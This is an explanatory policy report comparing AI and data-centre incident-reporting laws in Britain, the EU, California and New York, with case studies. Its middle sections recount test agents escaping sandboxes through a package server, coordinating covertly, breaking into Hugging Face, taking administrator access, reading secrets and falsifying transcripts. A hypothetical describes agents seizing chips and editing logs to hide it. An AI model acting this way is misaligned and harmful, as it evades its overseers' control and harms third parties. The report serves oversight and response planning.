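Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the rules would cover data centres with a "rated IT load", the power supply to the computers in normal operation, of at least 1 megawatt, according to the government's policy paper *Data centres* (2026). The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a data centre that a company runs purely for its own computing. In February a minister told MPs that these thresholds would cover the sites whose disruption could do most damage while sparing smaller operators (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

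A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt powers roughly 800 chips and 10 megawatts roughly 8,000. The 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3 would have been well over both thresholds. But a finished model can run on a few servers, in a building far too small to meet either threshold.

Ofcom would enforce the rules. Operators would have three months to give it their address and the names of their directors, a duty that other essential services do not have. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*, a record of the debate, the reason for this duty is that the government knows little about the data-centre industry. Ofcom's register of these details would also be a start on an emergency contact list, although a company's registered address is not much use for reaching someone at night.

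Under the current rules for essential services, companies report an incident only once it has significantly interrupted their service. Narayan explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) that a hacker waiting inside a water company's network would therefore go unreported. The Bill would widen the duty by requiring a data-centre operator to report an incident that has, or could have had, a significant impact on the computer systems behind its service, the continuity of that service, or the United Kingdom in some other way.

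The operator would have to notify Ofcom and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident. This first notice would need only the company's name, the service affected and brief details. A full report would be due within 72 hours of the operator becoming aware, and would cover the timing, the impact, whether the incident was continuing, and whether trouble at another regulated company had caused it. The operator would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, and tell them.

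These rules suit the kind of emergency that data centres have already had. In July 2022 two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in a heatwave and took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals. When a site fails like this, its operator and customers know at once that something is wrong.

None of this is in force. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Once the Bill becomes law, ministers will still need to make regulations to bring the data-centre duties into force and to define a "significant" impact.

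### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses systemic risk. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

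The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines where the Act refers only to "undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The five-day category is the most relevant to loss of control, because it includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

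California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That means one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
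- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Only the last item on the list covers incidents in which nobody has yet been harmed.

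New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also had a broader definition of an incident. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

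| | Britain (Bill) | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Data-centre operators | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| To whom | Ofcom and the NCSC | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First report | 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours |
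| Maximum fine | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, as introduced | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Not yet law | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In California, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline for other incidents is 15 days, which is far too slow for an emergency. A US nuclear plant must alert local officials within minutes of declaring an emergency.

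The laws also differ in what a government can do with a report. The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Britain, the NCSC could help the operator and warn other possible victims, while Ofcom could inspect the site and order interim security measures. California's office can pass a report to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop anything. New York's office will publish annual reports on the large developers, which may improve their behaviour over time but will not help during an incident.

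### An incident that could go unreported

Suppose a developer rents space in a British data centre and uses several hundred AI agents for its own research. One weekend, the agents find a mistake in the access settings that lets them start jobs on chips reserved for another project. They run extra copies of themselves on those chips and edit the activity logs to hide it. An engineer discovers this nine days later. The power, cooling and network have worked without fault throughout.

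The data-centre operator has seen only busy chips, as it would expect from a paying customer. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the Bill's requirements focus on an operator's own networks and systems, and the incident hasn't affected those. A lawyer could argue that the incident belongs in the Bill's last category, because it could have had a significant impact on the country in some other way. But the 24 hours begin only when the operator becomes aware of the incident, and the developer doesn't have to tell it. The Bill's duty to notify customers applies to the operator.

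The developer would probably have nothing to report in the EU either, because nobody has come to harm and the copies never left its own machines. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market, so it may not apply to one that only the developer's staff can use.

California's law comes closest to requiring a report, because editing the logs deceives the developer. The developer would still have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, and it might be tempted to blame a badly configured scheduler instead. If it did report, the report could reach California 24 days after the incident began, and New York's deadline would shorten that to 12 days. If the agents had taken the chips without hiding it, neither state would be likely to receive a report, because loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured.

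The British government might learn nothing about a loss of control on British soil, even if every company obeyed the law. The government's new clause on AI agents could fix this if ministers define an agent broadly enough. The business committee wanted mandatory reporting regardless. In the meantime, a data-centre operator could require tenants by contract to tell it about such incidents. It could also report anything odd it noticed itself, such as a surge of outgoing traffic. California's reporting system is open to the public as well as developers.

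### Whether near misses should count

Under the Bill's most disputed wording, only data centres would have to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact but did not. If a cooling system failed and an engineer restarted it ten minutes before the chips overheated, the data centre would probably have to report it, while a water company with a similar scare would not. Narayan justified the difference by citing the economy's heavy dependence on data centres.

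Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed deleting the words. Her amendment, in the UK Parliament's mid-August list, would have limited reporting to incidents that have had, are having or are likely to have a significant impact. She also wanted to narrow the general definition of an incident, which applies to every industry, from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to one "likely to have" it.

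Supporters of narrower rules argue that companies will report too much. The trade association techUK complained that "technically any phishing email" is capable of having a significant impact on a company with weak defences. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity workers, told MPs that without clear thresholds companies may be tempted to over-report, which would make more work for regulators. Narayan replied that nobody would have to report an unsuccessful phishing email because it would be unlikely to have a significant impact.

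His answer works for a water company but is less convincing for a data centre, because the words "could have had" set no minimum likelihood. Almost any phishing email could conceivably have brought down the site.

Ofcom may struggle to handle a large number of reports. One of its executives, Natalie Black, described data centres as "quite a substantial increase" in its responsibilities, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*. The NCSC is busy too. It counted 204 nationally significant incidents in twelve months, up from 89 the year before, according to TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026). In November a Lords committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

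Even so, Parliament should keep the words in the Bill. Suppose engineers catch an AI agent trying to switch off a data centre's backup power and block it in time. The attempt has had no impact and, once blocked, is unlikely to have one. Under Neville-Jones's wording, the operator could keep it to itself, and no other data centre would learn to look for the same thing. Ministers have promised to consult on detailed thresholds, and including a list of examples in them would do more to prevent pointless reports than changing the Bill. The witnesses who worried about over-reporting also said companies report too little under the current rules.

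### Small incidents with unusual causes

Under the Bill, whether an incident is significant depends mainly on its scale, such as how many users it affected, for how long and over how wide an area. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argued in written evidence that these criteria overlook an important difference between AI failures and ordinary software faults. Engineers can trace an ordinary fault through the code, but a trained model may fail because of a statistical pattern that no human wrote or checked, which makes its failures harder to predict.

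PauseAI UK described how this could happen. An AI system at an essential service fails in an unexpected way. The company classifies the incident by its effects, and nobody recognises that the failure is a new type. The failure then happens again at another company using the same kind of model, possibly with much worse results.

The criteria include whether an incident compromised the confidentiality or integrity of data, so the group exaggerated when it called them purely quantitative. But none of them depends on whether the cause was new, and a test based on size will exclude a strange failure that staff contained quickly. The wording "could have had" would catch some of these cases at data centres, but it would not help with an AI system at a water company.

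PauseAI UK wanted a new type of AI failure to count towards an incident's significance, even if somebody had prevented the damage. Companies would have to describe the AI system's role in the incident, and the government's cyber incident team would have 72 hours to pass the technical details to the AI Security Institute. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, turned these proposals into amendments.

Narayan rejected the amendments on 5 February, in a debate that TheyWorkForYou also published. He said that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk. The MP who had moved the amendments withdrew them, so the committee did not vote. Narayan's objection is weak, because asking whether an AI system was involved in an incident does not make AI more important than other risks, such as ransomware. The government nevertheless added a clause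 about AI agents eight months later.

A better objection is that an engineer in the middle of an incident cannot know whether a failure is new to the whole industry. PauseAI UK suggested a shared register of known failures and a rule that companies should report when in doubt. Sending relevant reports to the AI Security Institute would be simpler and would not require engineers to make that judgement. Without those reports, the institute has to rely on voluntary disclosure and public reports to find out how AI systems fail in essential services.

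### Reporting during the response

A company's first-day report will often contain mistakes. In the *Deployment corrections* scenario, the security team initially blamed an outside hacker for what the model had done. The British Bill allows for this by requiring very little information in the first 24 hours. Under the EU code, developers report to the best of their knowledge, send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California lets a developer correct its report later. New York's 72-hour deadline leaves less time for investigation than California's 15 days, so early reports there will probably be less accurate but more useful.

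Several reports may be due at once. For example, a developer might lose control of a model that damages the developer's own British data centre and then disables hospital systems in Germany, leaving some patients injured and others still in danger. If all four laws were in force, the developer could owe a first notice in Britain and an urgent one in California within 24 hours, a report to the EU by the end of the second day, and a full British report and a New York one by the end of the third. The same few people who are trying to stop the model would probably have to prepare all five reports, for five authorities.

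UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, told MPs that many of its members already report the same cyber incident under several sets of rules. The Conservative MP Alison Griffiths argued that this slows the response and makes the reports worse, because the same staff have to handle parallel processes. Her party proposed that the government publish plans for a single reporting channel. The Labour MP Allison Gardner said that her work on something similar for AI regulation in the health service had been "incredibly difficult".

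The Bill goes a small way towards this by requiring each report to go to Ofcom and the NCSC at the same time. California's emergency office can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. Neither measure helps a company that has to report in both Europe and the United States. A common form for the first notice would be the easiest improvement, since every government needs to know who is reporting, what has happened and whether it is still going on.

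### Secrecy and liability

An incident report can show attackers how to target the company that wrote it. California exempts reports from its public-records law, and officials who share them must consider trade secrets, public safety and the developer's security. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information. In Britain, the NCSC could share details to manage an incident, prevent another or serve the public interest, but only after consulting the regulator and the company.

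Too much secrecy can also hamper the response to an incident. Telecompaper reported that the British government planned to restrict international sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This would keep companies' weaknesses from being shared around the world. But if a rogue agent spread from London to a data centre in Singapore or Japan, British officials might be unable to pass on what the operator had told them.

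Customers have to be able to trust the warnings they receive. Exclaimer, which sells email products, pointed out that a genuine notice may ask people to change their passwords, just as a fraudulent one would. It advised companies to set up trusted channels in advance and give customers a separate way to check a message, Business Quarter reported. Exclaimer has a commercial interest in the subject, but its advice is sound and applies equally to government orders.

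Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. None of the four laws offers immunity in return for prompt reporting. American aviation comes close to this, since pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI incidents would encourage honesty about near misses, although it should not protect a company that had ignored an obvious danger.

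Fines have the opposite effect, because they penalise companies for not reporting. When the MP Bradley Thomas asked whether a British company could get into trouble for reporting too late, Narayan said that regulators would consider timeliness as one part of a company's overall compliance. Baroness Morgan of Cotes and Baroness Kidron wanted to go further and proposed personal fines for senior executives whose neglect led to a failure to comply, according to UK Parliament's list of 21 August. That would get executives' attention, but it might also lead them to have a lawyer read every report before it was sent, which is hard to do well in 24 hours.

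California's maximum fine of a million dollars is too small to matter much to a large developer. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for five hours costs the same amount, at two dollars per chip-hour, so a company that expected a report to interrupt its training run for longer than that would save money by not reporting. The EU's maximum is 600 million euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion. California relies more on employees to raise the alarm. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they alert the authorities to a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

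## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Hugging Face removed the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to discover that they were its own.

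Switching the agents off was easy and did not require cutting power to a building. But OpenAI was slow to respond because the warning signs did not reach, or did not alarm, the people who could act on them.

### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could install software from an internal package server, and they used this server to make contact with each other and to get out of the sandboxes.

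The best independent account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

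Many of those that did had a task with no known solution. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI (2026) first said publicly that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

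### From the first message to the shutdown

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's account comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and its later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first message, asking other agents for a missing file |
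| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server. Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
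| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take their first action against Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy private data. Their last action comes at 14:14 on the 13th, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
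| 19 July | A security alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives and locks away their weights |

OpenAI could have prevented the attack on at least three occasions. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June the staff on call found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered.

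The team leader in the *Deployment corrections* scenario had permission to shut a model down, but the decision of 27 June shows that permission is not enough, because the staff on call had correctly identified the source of the alert and still saw no reason to act. A rule requiring staff to stop the test whenever an agent is found outside its sandbox would not have depended on their judgement.

### Stopping the agents

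Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems by cutting network access. It then closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did all of this without knowing which model it was dealing with.

It had more trouble with the investigation. Its staff wanted to use AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. An operator should have a model like this ready before an AI emergency, particularly since its usual supplier might be the company whose agents are attacking it.

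On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model, and they got in with keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI said none of this affected customer data or its products.

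Much of the break-in happened after the alert at 12:03. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and the first attempt to stop the test came five and a half hours after the alert. Within hours of acting, responders had shut down programs the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the server that the agents had used for messages. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again and had initially cut all outbound network access from its research sandboxes.

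The model took longer to shut down. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic. Although OpenAI controlled the machines and wanted to stop the models, it took ten days from the alert to find the last active copy. A government that ordered a company to stop a model would have to allow for a similar search, and would have no easy way to tell when the search was complete.

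### Who told whom

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face soon after the disclosure of 16 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates it to 16 July. Neither company realised during this contact that they were both parties to the same incident.

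The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had seen the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. By then, three or four days had passed since the companies' first conversation, although each held evidence that the other needed. With a secure channel for exchanging technical details, they might have made the connection in an afternoon.

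Law enforcement first heard about the attack from the victim. Hugging Face had reported it by 16 July, and OpenAI noticed its agents' role only after somebody had alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

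OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it learned what had happened, and the public the next day. But by then eight weeks had passed since one of its teams first saw agents on the internet.

### What outsiders could check

A good deal of evidence survived. OpenAI kept a copy of the package server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July, and it saved copies of files the agents had left on an outside service before it removed them. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). No law had required this in advance, whereas Britain's new clause on AI agents would.

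Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

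OpenAI still limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier training runs and the events of 19 July. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had responded or what it planned to fix, and they did not see its technical report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

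The records were not fully reliable. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two statements may concern different records, but nobody outside the company has reconciled them. Data centres should therefore keep logs of network traffic and machine use where agents cannot reach them, so that investigators don't depend on the agents' own account.

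### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened the network limits on its research computers and put risky agents in stronger sandboxes. It also extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had mostly covered coding work inside the company. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

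On 19 July that rule would have stopped the test at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule also puts the burden of proof in the right place, because uncertainty leads to a pause rather than more discussion. OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the calculation itself, after it knew what to look for.

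Because of the shutdown, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and in August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

ExploitGym was still off when the technical report appeared, and less risky cybersecurity tests needed clearance before they could resume. OpenAI decides on each type of work separately and sets conditions on network access, monitoring and review. This process is far more careful than the 7 July restart. But OpenAI has not published the standard a test or model must meet, and it was still working out who in the company should approve a restart.

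### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

OpenAI's own report confirms the missed warnings, the early restart and the attack itself. The dispute is over what the company knew and what it told the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and said that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its spokesperson,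 Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's most important allegation is that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested the figure of 80, and it may include many trivial cases. If it is roughly right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents while under intense public scrutiny.

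Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. It might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

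### Whether any law required a report

The table shows when a first report would have been due under each of the four reporting regimes. One column counts from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked another company, and the other from 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over its package server.

| | Who would report | Due, counting from 20 July | Due, counting from 5 July | Whether the duty applied |
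|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Bill) | Data-centre operator | 21 July | 6 July | No, not yet law |
| EU | OpenAI | 25 July | 10 July | Arguable |
| California | OpenAI | 4 August | 20 July | Probably not |
| New York | OpenAI | 23 July | 8 July | No, starts in January 2027 |

The British rules would have been a poor fit even if they had been in force and the computers had been in Britain, because the data centre's operator might have seen nothing unusual.

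The EU had the strongest claim to a report. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. But the unreleased model caused most of the damage, and OpenAI could argue that the law did not cover that model. In either case, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

KQED concluded that California's law did not require a report, because the attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm and the law excludes safety tests of this kind. But the exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggested, because it covers tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, and ExploitGym measures hacking. METR later found that agents had falsified some of their transcripts. To argue that this deception required a report, the state would still have had to show that it was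 aimed at OpenAI's controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI says there was little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers rather than the automatic grader.

If the takeover of the server had been reportable as a near miss, with deadlines counted from 5 July, Britain's deadline would have fallen before OpenAI resumed testing, and New York's three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. California's would have fallen a week after the attack ended. An early report might not have changed anything, since OpenAI's own leaders had misread the same facts. But someone would have had to write those facts down for an outsider, and an official could have asked what the agents had been saying to one another.

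### A similar incident at the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident the same month. On 28 July it found that some agents had targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test of several models with internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, took 17 of them. In one case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's developer rejected it.

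The institute found no resulting harm. It then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Anthropic searched its own records after four incidents in which a partner's faulty set-up connected Claude, its main family of models, to the internet during tests. It found no other incidents as serious.

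The institute's disclosure was better than OpenAI's in that it gave the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, so readers could see that the behaviour occurred in about one run in twelve. A count of 80 incidents alone doesn't show whether they were common or extremely rare.

The institute also replayed the scenario to find the cause and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). To test whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, it told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Clearer instructions would therefore have been the wrong fix. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested,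 so their better behaviour may not carry over to real situations.

### What to check before a restart

On 7 July OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing a server, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. NC12's post-mortem duty would not have applied even in Britain, because no data centre had closed. Restart conditions for AI need to apply to the model and the task as well as the building.

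A company should first have to establish the cause, including why the agents behaved as they did. On 5 July OpenAI found and fixed a security flaw without having worked out why its agents were attacking the server. After a later investigation, it attributed their behaviour partly to training that had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles and partly to the unsolvable tasks. METR wants such investigations to examine whether the planned fixes would reliably address these root causes, and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Keeping 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million at two dollars per chip-hour. It would be more reasonable to let unrelated work resume early and keep the suspect models locked until the investigation ends.

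Replacement has to cover every credential the agents could have read, not only those they are known to have used. After 19 July, that meant 956 secrets at OpenAI alone. The keys used to issue credentials matter most, because an agent with a copy can issue itself a new credential whenever an old one is cancelled. The monitoring tools also need new credentials, or the agents may be able to interfere with the alarms.

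Investigators must also delete anything the agents left behind. The keys that helped a different model take over the server on 19 July had been there for six days. Investigators also have to search outside the company, because the agents used four accounts on other services during the attack, two of them to store or relay material. They should keep a sealed copy of whatever they delete.

The company should then account for every copy of the affected models, including old checkpoints and any models derived from them. OpenAI was late to discover that one checkpoint was running, which shows why an inventory should exist before an emergency. Cleaning the servers does not remove behaviour that the model has learned. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, and within about a day of the restart its agents had built another. Resuming from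 a checkpoint saved during that period could bring the problem back, so the last safe checkpoint may be much older than the most recent one. A data-centre operator could not judge whether a tenant's checkpoint was safe and would need a signed statement from the developer.

Finally, somebody has to test the fixes against a determined opponent. On 6 July the rebuilt server blocked three early attempts to reach the internet, but the agents got through 35 hours later, so a short test might have missed the weakness. A serious test would run many capable agents for several days on machines with no physical connection to anything else, and include tasks they cannot solve. People outside the development team should examine the results. METR's investigators were in the building and had the expertise, but OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of their work.

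## Exercises for AI emergencies

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alert to ExploitGym and still let the test continue. An exercise can reveal a mistake like that before it does harm. Governments, think tanks and at least one developer have held exercises for AI emergencies since 2024. Participants often found that they didn't know when an incident became an emergency, and that they had no way to shut down one system without shutting down many others. They only talked through scenarios, so the exercises have not shown whether a shutdown would work.

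### The first exercises

On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). They practised sharing information and coordinating a response between agencies and companies.

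Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together* reported that the exercise helped CISA identify the right people to contact at the companies. This result is modest but useful, because an agency loses time at the start of an emergency if it has to look for the right person.

A second exercise tested a draft playbook for such incidents with AI companies and infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations. CISA's summary, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, describes the exercise's aims and scenarios but doesn't explain what participants got wrong. The exercise's objectives cover cyber incidents and information sharing, but not loss of control.

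Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, hosted a full-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives explored what the next generation of AI could mean for national security, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### RAND's rogue-agent scenario

RAND, an American research institute, has run a more demanding exercise in which AI agents escape human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, which began in spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend what the president should do.

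Participants in the exercise first learned that a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, investigators blamed AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

Fifty people took part, including 17 current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials were in the fourth run, so the participants in the first three were mostly analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Their discussions are a better guide to what specialists think a government needs than to how ministers would behave.

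The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action around Taiwan. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options. The term seems too generous for a shared data centre, where isolation could cut off a hospital along with the agents.

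In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the government could do it. They said that the United States had no plan for finding and switching off compromised systems and had not built the means to carry one out. The government would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing. Some participants thought that shutdown switches would have to be physical, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command. They were thinking mainly of robots, vehicles and industrial controls, but the argument applies equally to a data centre whose management software the agents have taken over, as OpenAI's agents did with a research cluster in July.

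The scenario starts too late to test a shutdown order properly. By the time the participants know what they are facing, the agents have spread around the world and closing a few data centres would achieve little. A more useful exercise for data centres would begin a few days earlier, when the agents are still in two or three buildings and the evidence is ambiguous.

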